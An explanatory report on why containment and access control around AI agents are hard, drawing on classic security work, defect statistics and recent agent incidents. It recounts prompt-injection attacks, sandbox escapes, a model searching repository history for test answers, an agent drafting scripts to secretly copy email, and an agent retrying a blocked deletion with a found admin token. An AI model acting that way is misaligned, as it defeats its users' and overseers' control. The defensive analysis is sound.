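# How hard it is to build reliable containment and access control around AI systems

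## What containment and access control are supposed to guarantee

In computer security, containment means limiting what a program can reach, which limits the damage if it goes wrong. Access control means deciding which users and programs may read, change or run which things. Engineers have needed both since people with different rights first shared a computer, decades before today's AI products. Containment and access control matter for AI because companies now sell language models as agents, which run in a loop, using the result of each action to choose the next. An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests for another program to do something, such as run a command or send an email.

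Vendors surround these agents with safeguards. Assessing the evidence on whether engineers can build those safeguards correctly requires a standard of correctness, most of which dates from the 1970s.

### An agent with a mailbox

Suppose an office worker gives an agent access to her mailbox, a project folder on her laptop and a command line where it can run code. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe a typical request to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. Suppose she makes this request and also asks the agent to make a chart from an attached spreadsheet and reply to the colleague who sent it.

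The emails come in first, and strangers wrote some of them. Input handling is whatever the product does to label, strip or set apart this outside text before the model reads it. When the model makes a tool call, a permission check compares the call with what this agent is allowed to do. For example, the agent may search the mailbox but not delete messages. The chart script runs inside a sandbox, which limits the files, processes and networks that code inside it can reach. If the script tries to contact a server, egress control limits which outside systems it can send data to, usually through an allowlist, which forbids everything not on it. Finally, output handling applies before other programs act on what the agent produced, such as when the mail program displays the reply and its links or the spreadsheet program opens the file.

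A classifier is a model that labels an input, output or action as acceptable or not, with some rate of error. A product can apply one at different points, for example to an incoming email, a proposed command or an outgoing reply.

The attack surface of this arrangement is every interface through which untrusted code or data can affect it, including any email anyone sends her. Its trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. This includes the sandbox, the operating system underneath, and less obvious parts such as the code that reads the settings file.

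### Where the harm comes from

*How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account by Claude's developer, Anthropic, sorts the risks by source into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers.

User misuse includes carelessness as well as malice. The office worker might tell the agent to bypass a check that annoys her, or have it run a destructive command she does not understand. Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a code repository's history for the answers to a coding test. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes another case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026. After a reset of its context, one of OpenAI's agents wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the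 behaviour came from training against prompt injection.

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction, even though whoever wrote it had no right to instruct the model. It gives outside attackers a new method in addition to ordinary attacks on the software around the model. An agent that obeys instructions in a stranger's email becomes a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

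Sandboxes and egress control help against all three sources because they restrict actions regardless of their cause. Anthropic points out that if a password never enters the sandbox, nothing can carry it out, whoever or whatever is trying. Permissions work the same way, but the user often sets them, so they are weak against the user's own misuse. Input handling defends almost entirely against outsiders. Output handling helps against outsiders and against a model that produces something dangerous by itself.

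Classifiers could in principle catch any of the three. But a classifier that judges actions by what the user wanted has little basis for flagging something the user asked for. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving a prepared prompt to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt mixed routine instructions with one to send cloud credentials to an outside server. The agent complied in 24 of 25 repeats. The researcher was playing an outside attacker, but the instruction arrived with the user's authority, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped the attack.

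### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including people who could write and run their own programs on it. The usual defence, keeping outsiders away from the machine, could not stop a malicious user with a legitimate account. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building systems around a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The list is in effect a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and the permitted operations in the cells. For the email agent, the chart script's row would hold "read" under the attachment, "write" under the project folder and nothing under the mailbox.

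Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to undergo analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Without complete analysis and testing, nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

The report checked GCOS III, a mainframe operating system of the time, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not always apply. Treating the supervisor itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it and its supporting software came to 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Testers had also broken into the system several times already,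 so it was not tamper-proof.

The concept also has stated limits, since it assumes that the system always knows who every user is, that the equipment is physically safe and that the hardware works. The assumption about identity is the most troublesome for an agent, because a monitor can tell that a request came from the agent without knowing whose words prompted it. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor around agents, argues that authorisation often depends on where an instruction came from and on intent that nobody can specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or refuse must then err towards blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through. *Kairos* eases this trade-off by holding back an action's effects and deciding on them later.

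*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) stays closer to Anderson. Its monitor checks every tool call, keeps models out of the decision and computes its answer from a single string of text, which makes it about as small as a monitor can be. But that string may reveal little about what the action will do. *Tether* (2026) raises this problem for agents that use a command line, since existing monitors are designed for structured requests that name their targets, and shell commands often do not name theirs.

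### The confinement problem

A reference monitor can stop the agent from reading data it has no right to read. Preventing the agent from leaking data it may read is a separate problem, which *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) named the confinement problem. In Lampson's example, a customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be certain that the program cannot pass the data on. Lampson noticed that a leak is harder for the customer to detect than a wrong answer, because it generally leaves no sign.

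He sorted the leaks by channel. A program can leave data in storage that someone else can read, such as a shared file. It can hide data in a legitimate output, such as his example of the bill that the program's owner receives. Or it can use a covert channel, something never meant to carry information, such as its effect on the machine's load. The email agent has all three channels, and its legitimate channel can carry much more data than a bill because its job includes writing to people.

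Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would be sufficient. Lampson called it "quite impractical" because even innocent-looking calls to the operating system can leak information. His weaker rule requires any program the confined one calls to be either confined or trusted, and the operating system must be trusted. He also required the customer to determine everything the program puts into the legitimate and covert channels. A customer can do this for a bill by computing it from published prices, but a user who had to determine everything an email agent sends would have to write the replies.

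Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, his paper argued that a system can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels slows it unreasonably. Covert channels are still a problem. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, agents in separate virtual machines on shared hardware could still exchange test secrets in 2026 when OpenAI asked them to. Lipner's conclusion about legitimate channels does not hold for a program whose legitimate output is free prose. A designer of the email agent can reasonably promise that data leaves only through named channels to named recipients, but not that nothing leaks through an email the agent was right to send.

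### Principles for the rest of the design

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called preventing all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement". They explained that it is hard to meet because proving that a system does so requires showing that its designers anticipated every possible threat. Nobody at the time knew how to build a large system without flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

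Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles matter most for agents. Least privilege means a program gets only the access its current task needs. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They were also wary of systems that reuse the result of an earlier check to save time, because the user's rights may have changed.

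The principle of fail-safe defaults favors allowlists. A mistake in an allowlist tends to block something legitimate, and someone soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things tends to let something through, and normal use may never reveal it. Because normal use can miss such flaws, somebody has to find them by reading the code line by line, which is why the principle of economy of mechanism calls for keeping the design small.

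Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege had become a staple of practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". With agents, even least privilege is hard to specify. A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent's job is set by a written instruction and changes with the next one. Posting a comment on a bug report requires write access to one text box, while summarising it requires no write access. They also examined 11 attacks on real agents and named the principles that each one violated. By their descriptions, six breached least privilege, and in all 11 information flowed where it should not have, which is roughly the problem that concerned Lampson.

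### Fixed rules and probable ones

An egress allowlist either contains a domain or does not, so it answers the same request the same way every time, while a classifier makes mistakes at some rate. Anthropic reports that the classifier that approves commands in Claude Code blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of the overeager actions it should stop. The error rate also depends on how persistent the attacker is. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in about 5–6% of cases when they could adapt over 100 attempts. A model makes a poor reference monitor because attackers look for the cases it misses.

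Fixed rules cover only what somebody thought to write down. If an agent has permission to email the whole company, an allowlist won't stop it from sending everyone the payroll, but a classifier might. Researchers have largely not measured how much safety or usefulness is lost by choosing either kind of control. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that a probabilistic monitor called ProbGuard cut unsafe behaviour by about 65% in tests with household agents, which still completed about 80% of their tasks. The survey found no study that tried hard enforcement on the same tasks. It leans towards warnings in general and hard blocks for violations that are both severe and certain. Anthropic prefers to set the hard boundary first and steer the model's behaviour inside it. For an agent with access to someone's email, Anthropic's order looks safer, because the boundary still limits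 the damage when the classifier misses a violation.

### What "reliable" means

Anderson's method for building a secure system was to state the threats, model the required protection, turn the model into a design, implement the design, and show that each stage is faithful to the one before. A product in use adds another stage, because somebody has to install it and choose its settings. Reliability therefore depends on whether the policy is right, whether the code enforces it, and whether the system is configured as designed. A formal proof that the code enforces the policy doesn't show that the policy is right or that the system is configured correctly. When a classifier enforces the policy, even enforcement can only be measured as the percentage of cases it handles correctly.

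The policy can fail alone. Suppose the email agent's allowlist includes the AI company's own server, without which the product cannot work. Anthropic had this arrangement in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office tasks. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could get the agent to upload her other files to that server, into an attacker's account. The sandbox held and the egress filter let through exactly what the list permitted. Anthropic had assumed that a safe destination was safe whoever's account received the data. The repair was a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own credential. (Anthropic also files this under failures of home-made components, which is fair, but the filter was faithfully applying a bad rule.)

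A sound policy can still be enforced incorrectly. Claude Code's policy was that nothing in a project folder takes effect until the user confirms that she trusts the folder. But even when a user had every setting as intended, the code read the folder's own settings during start-up, before it asked her, and those settings could make commands run. Anthropic received three reports of flaws of this general kind between mid-2025 and January 2026, and fixed them by waiting for the user's answer before reading the settings. Saltzer and Schroeder had listed start-up among the moments that complete mediation has to cover.

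Configuration fails when, for example, an administrator opens the sandbox's network for a test and forgets to close it. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a larger case. Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models, ran hacking exercises that were supposed to be offline and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one exercise, the fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and the model broke into the real website. OpenAI stressed that this took no sophisticated escape from the sandbox. Irregular paused the evaluations and added safeguards to the environment.

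The same post describes an incident that looks similar but had a different cause. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately turned on internet access so that agents could fetch tools during an exercise on a simulated network. Its instructions named some systems as off limits but did not explain how the agents could use the internet connection, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services. The network was configured as intended but the policy was incomplete, so checking the network settings would not have prevented this incident, though it would have prevented Irregular's. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at the security vendor Forescout, also finds different causes across the year's incidents, with models exploiting flaws in the isolation in some and configuration errors leaving a route open in others.

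## How often security code is wrong: the record of ordinary software

A safeguard with a sound policy and correct settings can still fail because of a mistake in its code. Sandboxes, proxies and permission checks are programs like any other, and researchers have counted mistakes in programs for decades.

### Defects per thousand lines

The usual measure is defect density, the number of known defects per thousand lines of code. Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete* (2004) gives an industry average of about 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines of delivered software. It also reports that in the early 1990s Microsoft's applications division found 10 to 20 defects per thousand lines in its own testing and about 0.5 per thousand in the released product.

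*An Overview of Software Defect Density* (Shah, Morisio and Torchiano, 2012) collected figures for 109 projects from 19 earlier papers. The average was about 7.5 post-release defects per thousand lines of code, but the median was 4.3 and the standard deviation was about 8, so the average describes few of the projects well. A 2013 survey by Coverity, which sells a tool for finding mistakes in source code, found only 0.59 defects per thousand lines in open-source programs and 0.72 in proprietary ones.

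These figures differ partly because people count different things. Coverity's tool reports only mistakes it can recognise from the code, so it would probably miss a permission check that uses the wrong list. A company's bug tracker contains whatever testers and users noticed and reported, which may include a misspelt menu. Some counts start before release and others after, and researchers disagree on whether to include comments and blank lines in a program's length.

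Even if everyone defined defects the same way, a popular program would show more of them than an obscure one of the same quality, because more people run into them. Defect density therefore partly measures how hard people have looked, so a low figure may not mean that a program has few defects.

### A worked example

If a company wrote its own 10,000-line proxy to enforce the egress allowlist for its email agent, the proxy would have between 5 and 75 defects. The low figure uses Microsoft's density of 0.5 defects per thousand lines, and the high figure uses the 7.5 from the survey of 109 projects.

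Most of those defects would have nothing to do with security. Alhazmi, Malaiya and Ray (2007) compared known vulnerabilities with known defects in several versions of Windows and found ratios of roughly 2% or less. The share should be higher for the proxy, because most of its code either reads data from untrusted programs or decides what to let through, whereas most of an operating system isn't there to keep attackers out. The table assumes shares of 5% and 20%.

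If defects occur independently of one another, the chance that there are no security-relevant ones is e^(−n), where n is the expected number.

| Defects per thousand lines | Total defects | Share relevant to security | Expected security defects | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5% | 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 1 | 37% |
| 7.5 | 75 | 5% | 3.75 | 2% |
| 7.5 | 75 | 20% | 15 | practically zero |

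So the answer runs from "probably fine" to "certainly flawed", depending on two numbers that the company doesn't know about its own code. The estimate is still useful for comparing designs. At the same density, a proxy of 2,000 lines would have a fifth as many security defects, which is one argument for keeping the enforcing code small. (For a program this small, a mathematical proof can sometimes replace the estimate, as it did for the operating-system kernel seL4.)

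The estimate doesn't show whether an attacker could reach a given defect, or how much damage the defect would do. It leaves out the libraries that the proxy uses and the operating system underneath, which are far longer than 10,000 lines. It also leaves out mistakes in the policy, such as the one in Claude Cowork's egress allowlist.

The published densities may also be too low for security code. As Saltzer and Schroeder noted, normal use may never reveal a mistake that lets through something it should block, so such defects aren't counted until somebody looks for them.

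### The faults that persist

Unlike densities, two well-known public rankings show which mistakes programmers make. One is from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and the other is from OWASP, a non-profit that works on web security. They measure different things and partly disagree.

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* ranks types of mistake by the published vulnerabilities they caused. The top two are forms of injection, in which a program treats an attacker's data as code or commands. Cross-site scripting, which puts an attacker's script into a web page, is first. SQL injection, which changes a command to a database, is second, although parameterised queries, which keep the data separate from the command, have existed for decades. Missing authorization, where the program never checks whether users are allowed to do what they ask, rose from ninth to fourth.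 Four related access-control faults rank between 17th and 24th.

As MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) explains, the ranking draws on 39,080 vulnerabilities published between June 2024 and June 2025. Each type of mistake gets a score:

Score = 100 × F × S

F is the number of vulnerabilities that the mistake caused, rescaled so that the rarest type of mistake gets 0 and the most common gets 1. S is their average severity, rescaled the same way. The formula doesn't include how much software exists or how many programs anyone examined, so the ranking doesn't show how likely a particular program is to contain an SQL injection flaw.

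OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) comes closer to showing how likely a fault is, because it starts from the share of tested applications with at least one fault of a given kind. An application with 4,000 instances of a fault counts the same as an application with one. Contributors supplied data on more than 2.8 million applications. Broken access control ranked first, affecting 3.73% of tested applications on average. Security misconfiguration rose from fifth place to second, with 3.00%, and injection fell from third to fifth.

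OWASP warns that its data mostly covers what automated tests can find, so the small percentages are less reassuring than they look. An automated test can try thousands of malformed inputs, but it has trouble detecting that one customer can open another's invoice, because it has no information about who should see what. For this reason OWASP takes only eight of its ten categories from the data and lets practitioners vote for the other two. Its ranking also accounts for how easy a fault is to exploit and how much harm it does, so cryptographic failures rank only fourth, although they affected slightly more applications (3.80%) than broken access control.

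MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* applies the Top 25 formula to a much smaller set, 182 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and the weaknesses rank in a very different order.

| Fault | MITRE, all published vulnerabilities | MITRE, exploited vulnerabilities | OWASP category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1st | 10th | Injection, 5th |
| SQL injection | 2nd | not in the top ten | Injection, 5th |
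| Operating-system command injection | 9th | 1st | Injection, 5th |
| Missing authorization | 4th | not in the top ten | Broken access control, 1st |
| Misconfiguration | no entry | no entry | Security misconfiguration, 2nd |

Operating-system command injection lets an attacker run commands on the machine, which probably explains why attackers prefer it to cross-site scripting. The absence of missing authorization from the exploited list is weaker evidence of what attackers prefer, because MITRE notes that attacks on authorization can be hard to detect, since the malicious request may look like any other. Misconfiguration is on neither MITRE list because published vulnerabilities are mostly flaws in a product, and one company's wrong setting usually isn't.

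Movements up and down the lists also need careful reading, because they can reflect changes in how vulnerabilities are grouped rather than changes in the code. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) gives an example relevant to least privilege. The general category for mishandled privileges had 219 vulnerabilities in the 2025 data and dropped out of the Top 25. Under the previous year's counting method, which folded narrower categories into broader ones, it would have had 633 and would probably have stayed in. OWASP's categories have also changed. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), a commentary from a security company that does penetration testing, points out that they have grown from specific vulnerabilities into broad catch-all terms.

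Even with those reservations, the rankings support the claim that injection, access control and configuration remain common problems. Avoiding them means getting small things right every time. A developer has to build every database query safely and check access before every operation, and an administrator has to choose every setting correctly. OWASP thinks misconfiguration is rising because applications' behaviour increasingly depends on configuration. Agents' behaviour also depends on it, through permission settings, tool lists and allowlists.

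### Two attempts to confine code inside a language

Most of the software in these rankings does some other job and has to be secure as well. Java's Security Manager and the JavaScript library vm2 were built solely to contain untrusted code. Both tried to do this inside the language runtime, the software that executes a program's code, so that trusted and untrusted code could run in the same process.

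The Security Manager dates from Java 1.0, when browsers used Java to run small programs from websites. When code tried to open a file or a network connection, Java's standard library first called the manager. In its mature form, the mechanism normally required every piece of code in the chain of calls leading to the request to have permission. This was meant to prevent the confused deputy problem, in which untrusted code gets a trusted library to open a file for it.

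The design spread its checks across the standard library, so anyone adding a feature that used files or the network had to remember to include one. Library authors had to work out which permissions their code needed, and application developers had to grant them, often to their own code as well. Forgetting a permission broke the application, and granting too many meant the manager protected very little.

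OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021) marked Java's Security Manager for removal because it had not been the main protection for Java on users' machines for many years and developers had rarely used it on servers. In *JEP 486*, Mullan and Buckley (2024) proposed disabling it and expected no effect on the vast majority of applications, which suggests that few had been relying on it. Developers have been unable to turn it on since Java 24. Mullan (2024) reported in *Integrated* that about 95% of the changes needed to disable it were to tests and to the specifications of other parts of Java. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* says that a future release will remove what remains of the Security Manager's programming interface.

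Unlike the Security Manager, which faded from lack of use, the vm2 library had many users but kept breaking. It lets a program on Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, execute code from someone it doesn't trust. The library wraps objects that pass between the untrusted code and the host program, so that the untrusted code never holds an unwrapped host object. This works only if the library covers every route by which an object can cross, and JavaScript has a great many.

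The CyberSec Guru's *Security Alert* lists seven escapes from the JavaScript sandbox vm2 in 2022 and 2023. After the last, in July 2023, its maintainer, Patrik Simek, announced he was discontinuing the project. According to HackingPassion, a security blog, vm2 came back in October 2025 with all known problems fixed. Another critical flaw followed three months later. heise's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* explains that untrusted code could get around vm2's filtering of functions that JavaScript runs when a delayed operation finishes. In May 2026, CSO Online's *13 new critical holes in JavaScript sandbox allow execution of arbitrary code* reported thirteen critical vulnerabilities and urged users to move to the latest version, then 3.11.2.

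Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the flaws. HackingPassion credits Simek with finding or coordinating twelve of the May advisories and then fixing the flaws. It also notes that vm2 still supported Node.js version 6, which lacks the newer isolation methods that would have made vm2 safer. The maintainer is actively looking after the library again, but after this many escapes there is little reason to assume that the May fixes closed the last escape route.

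Neither project could meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse completely. The boundary ran through the language and its standard library, so every new language feature could open another way across. This is a strong argument for putting the boundary outside the language runtime, where untrusted code has fewer ways to reach it.

### How Android reduced memory errors

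The record of memory errors in Android, Google's phone operating system, is much more encouraging. A program written in C or C++ can write past the end of a block of memory, or keep using a block after releasing it. An attacker who controls what gets written can often take over the program. These faults are old and serious, and three of the ten types on MITRE's list of exploited weaknesses are memory errors.

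Memory-safe languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent most of these errors, either by rejecting the faulty code at compile time or by stopping it when it runs. Google began using them for most new Android code. Its 2022 article *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. In November 2025, Google's *Rust in Android* reported that the share had fallen below 20% for the first time.

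Google did this without rewriting most of its old code. It had found that vulnerabilities are concentrated in new and recently changed code, since people gradually find and fix the ones in older code. Its 2024 article *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* estimates that five-year-old code has a vulnerability density 3.4 to 7.4 times lower than new code. So once new code stopped adding memory errors, the total fell as engineers fixed the old ones.

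By late 2025, Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with Google's historical figure of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. At these densities, the 10,000-line proxy would have about ten memory-safety vulnerabilities if written in C++ and 0.002 if written in Rust.

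The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people have spent many more years searching the C and C++ code. But a difference of several thousand times is far too large for that to explain all of it. (The ten vulnerabilities in the C++ version would also be more than the 3.75 that the earlier example gave for a high density and a 5% share. That share looks too low for C++ code that handles hostile data.)

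Simek, vm2's maintainer, repairs each escape after somebody finds it, but the design that allowed it stays in place. Google's use of Rust in Android mostly prevents programmers from making the mistake in new code. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks in sections marked "unsafe", and Android's one potential vulnerability was in such a section, but reviewers know exactly where those sections are.

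Parameterised queries could have done the same for SQL injection, but developers can still build queries by joining strings. Some do, which is one reason SQL injection is still second on MITRE's list. Removing the conditions for a fault seems to work best when the safe way to write the code is the only convenient way.

It is hard to see what the equivalent of a memory-safe language would be for access control. A compiler can detect that a program is reading past the end of a block of memory, because that is wrong in every program, but it can't determine whether a particular employee may read a particular file, because that depends on the company. A proxy written in Rust can still send payroll data to the wrong server, and Java's Security Manager failed even though Java is memory-safe.

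### Whether AI products repeat the old faults

A company that builds an agent today could in principle avoid many of these faults, because they have long been public knowledge. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on whether companies do. In 2025, the team, from IBM Research, tried to break into two proprietary agent products to find out whether stricter coding standards and formal reviews had made such products safer than the open-source agents that other researchers had mostly studied.

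The first product is an agent that reads bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and proposes repairs. A project's owner starts it by tagging a report, which an outsider may have written. Eykholt and colleagues could get the agent to run their own commands on the vendor's servers. When asked afterwards, the developers said they had relied on three protections.

The developers treated tagging a report as the owner's approval, reasoning that users who do so "are consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But GitHub's formatting allows hidden text that the agent still reads, so an owner could approve instructions she had never seen.

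Another was an allowlist of commands. The developers had started with commands that agents often used in benchmark tests, removed the ones that looked dangerous, and banned certain options on the rest. Some of the remaining commands had little-known features that could run any other command. An allowlist is safe only if someone understands everything each command on it can do, but these developers had approved commands based on how agents normally used them.

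The developers had also trusted their existing cloud systems, which had hosted other applications without trouble. Monitoring on those systems looked for suspicious activity from outside addresses, so it raised no alarm when the agent acted from a trusted internal service. The agent ran in a container, a lightweight form of sandbox, which did not confine it properly. From inside the container, the testers could reach storage that held copies of other projects.

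The second product was a platform where customers could design their own agents and give them tools. Its developers had left out most restrictions because they assumed customers would add safeguards before putting an agent to real use. But the customers' code ran on the vendor's servers from the start. The containers it ran in had unrestricted internet access and held leftover certificates and internal addresses. Some data also persisted between sessions, so one user might have been able to see another's data.

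This second test is also some evidence against relying on the model to refuse unsafe requests. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the container, the model flagged it as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The testers didn't really need the model to do this, because a debugging feature let customers run their own tools directly.

Most of these problems are familiar from ordinary software: excessive privileges, no egress control, leftover credentials, a badly chosen allowlist. Eykholt and colleagues recommend familiar repairs, such as treating all code that an agent runs as untrusted, confining it with minimal rights, allowing connections only to named destinations, and clearing secrets out of the environment. They also want vendors to log the agent's own steps, which the products did not always do.

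Two products are too few to say how common these faults are. The testers also had the source code of at least the first product, which sped up their work, though they believe a determined attacker could have managed without it. The tests do show that formal review inside a company can miss decades-old faults.

To see whether things had improved since 2025, the IBM team also examined the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on its user's computer. OpenClaw had many more defences than the two earlier products, including containers for running tools and allowlists for chats, plugins and tools. But its main session ran outside the sandbox by default, with all the user's rights. In theory, the agent could therefore follow an attacker's instructions to edit its own settings and switch off its defences.

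OpenClaw's allowlist rules could apply to everything or to a single agent, session or tool, and a complicated order of precedence determined which rule took effect. Eykholt and colleagues worry that users will write rules that don't do what they intend. An automatic audit won't catch this, because it has access to the rule but not to the user's intent. Each extra safeguard had brought more configuration, and misconfiguration was already a growing problem in ordinary web applications.

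The eleven attacks on commercial agents that Christodorescu and colleagues describe give a slightly wider view. Besides the improper information flow in all eleven and the six breaches of least privilege, the case descriptions show four violations of complete mediation, in which some action or piece of data escaped a proper check. In three, the attacker could tamper with something the system trusted, such as the agent's own settings or its stored memories. One case exploited what the paper calls the human weak link, with tricks that usually work on people and in this case worked on the agent. (The paper's summary table assigns the principles a little differently in at least two cases.)

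These counts aren't rates either, since Christodorescu and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate different kinds of attack. But every principle in the tally is older than language models, and they themselves liken several of the cases to the code injection that follows a memory error in C.

Engineers can fix an open network or a leftover password in an agent product as they would in any other, but they don't yet have a way to stop prompt injection at its source. Android's engineers could reduce memory errors by changing programming languages, because a compiler can recognise those errors. An agent has to take some instructions from the material it reads, such as a tool's documentation, and Christodorescu and colleagues regard separating those from an attacker's instructions as an open problem. For now, engineers have to assume that some prompt injection will succeed and limit what the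 agent can do when it does.

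## Deciding what the system may do, and who approves it

If some prompt injections will succeed, the damage depends on what the agent is permitted to do at the time. People can set those permissions in advance or approve actions as they come up, but both are harder with agents than with ordinary software.

### A task that changes midway

Unlike a phone app, an agent gets a new task whenever its user types one, and users often leave out details. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent on GitLab, a site where programmers store code and track issues such as bugs. The user asks it to comment on issue 745 that the work is done, then summarise that issue.

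| Access | "Comment on issue 745 that we're done" | "Summarise issue 745" |
|---|---|---|
| Open issue 745 | Yes | Yes |
| Write in its comment box | Yes | No |
| Open other issues that 745 depends on | No | Unclear |
| Anything else in GitLab or the browser session | No | No |

Christodorescu and colleagues write out the permissions for the comment, and the permissions for the summary follow from the wording of the request. If the system only ever added permissions, the agent could still post comments while working on the summary, and a stranger's text in the issue could get it to post something the user never asked for. So the system also has to remove permissions as soon as the user changes the task.

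The "unclear" entry is harder to decide. If issue 745 depends on another issue, a good summary may need both, and Christodorescu and colleagues treat reading the second issue as a legitimate adjustment of the task. But the agent's reason for reading it came from text on the page, which an outsider may have written. An attacker could write similar text to send the agent to a confidential issue. Whether the adjustment is legitimate depends on who wrote the text and how far it changes the task, and current agents have no reliable record of who wrote what.

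The system could clear the agent's context and derive new permissions from the user's latest words alone. That is secure, but the agent loses everything it learned during the first task. Christodorescu and colleagues leave open how to change permissions safely while untrusted text is still in the context.

### Working out permissions from the request

Organisations have long faced a milder version of this problem with their staff. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), they settled for granting permissions by role, such as "developer" or "accountant", because nobody could issue a person new permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out which permissions it needs when someone assigns the work. However capable the agent is, it can't misuse a credential that the system never issues.

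This is true of withheld credentials, but it assumes that the software withholds the right ones. Usually a language model has to translate the request into rules. *Environment Steering* (2026) does this for each task, and acknowledges that some of its rules may be too strict and others too permissive. In *ActGov* (2026), a model only proposes rules, and a formal verifier checks them for gaps and conflicts before the agent runs. The verifier can't determine whether the user wanted the linked issue in her summary, because she didn't specify that in her request.

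Another approach is to train the agent to use less authority. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that on kinds of task absent from training, a trained agent behaved safely in all 1,020 episodes, compared with 689 for the untrained agent. Both were instructed to use as little authority as possible. The trained agent came from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, the other two runs had about 86% safe successes, compared with 98% for the best. Training only changes how the agent tends to use its permissions, which stay as broad as before.

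A written rules file has the same limitation. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared such files with an enforced gate for four coding agents, but found too few violations to draw a conclusion. With a neutral file and no gate, agents committed violations in only 4 of 60 runs. But in one run with the gate, an agent tried a forbidden deletion seven times. It reported that the gate had blocked the deletion with every credential it tried, including an administrator's token from a backup file.

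### Access that comes with the environment

The administrator's token is an example of ambient authority, meaning access a program has because of where it runs, without anyone granting it for the task. A developer's laptop typically has many sources of it, such as saved passwords, logged-in browser sessions and keys stored in environment variables (settings a program inherits from whatever started it). Any command the agent runs there inherits the same access.

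Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, tested a simple agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with and without secrets in its environment. With secrets present, the agent exposed them in all ten runs. After Goel removed them, it exposed none and still completed its task every time. Ten runs on an artificial task are weak evidence of how often this happens in real products, but an agent can't leak secrets that aren't there. Filtering injected instructions out of files was much less effective in the same experiment, reducing unsafe runs from nine in ten to five in ten.

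Real tasks do need some credentials, and there are several ways to supply them.

| How the agent gets access | What a hijacked agent could use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own credentials | Everything the user can reach | Almost no set-up, but the most exposure |
| A role with its own account | Everything that any of the agent's tasks might need | Someone has to define the role and keep it narrow |
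| A short-lived token for one task | What this task needs, until the token expires | The service has to support narrow tokens, and something has to predict the task's needs |
| Credentials held outside the sandbox | Whatever a proxy will do on request, but not the credential itself | Someone has to write and maintain the proxy |

A role can create a confused deputy when several people share the agent. Goel describes a company assistant with broad access to source code. An employee who can't open a certain project can ask the assistant for its contents, and the assistant fetches them with its own authority. One fix is an on-behalf-of token, which limits the agent to the rights of whoever is asking.

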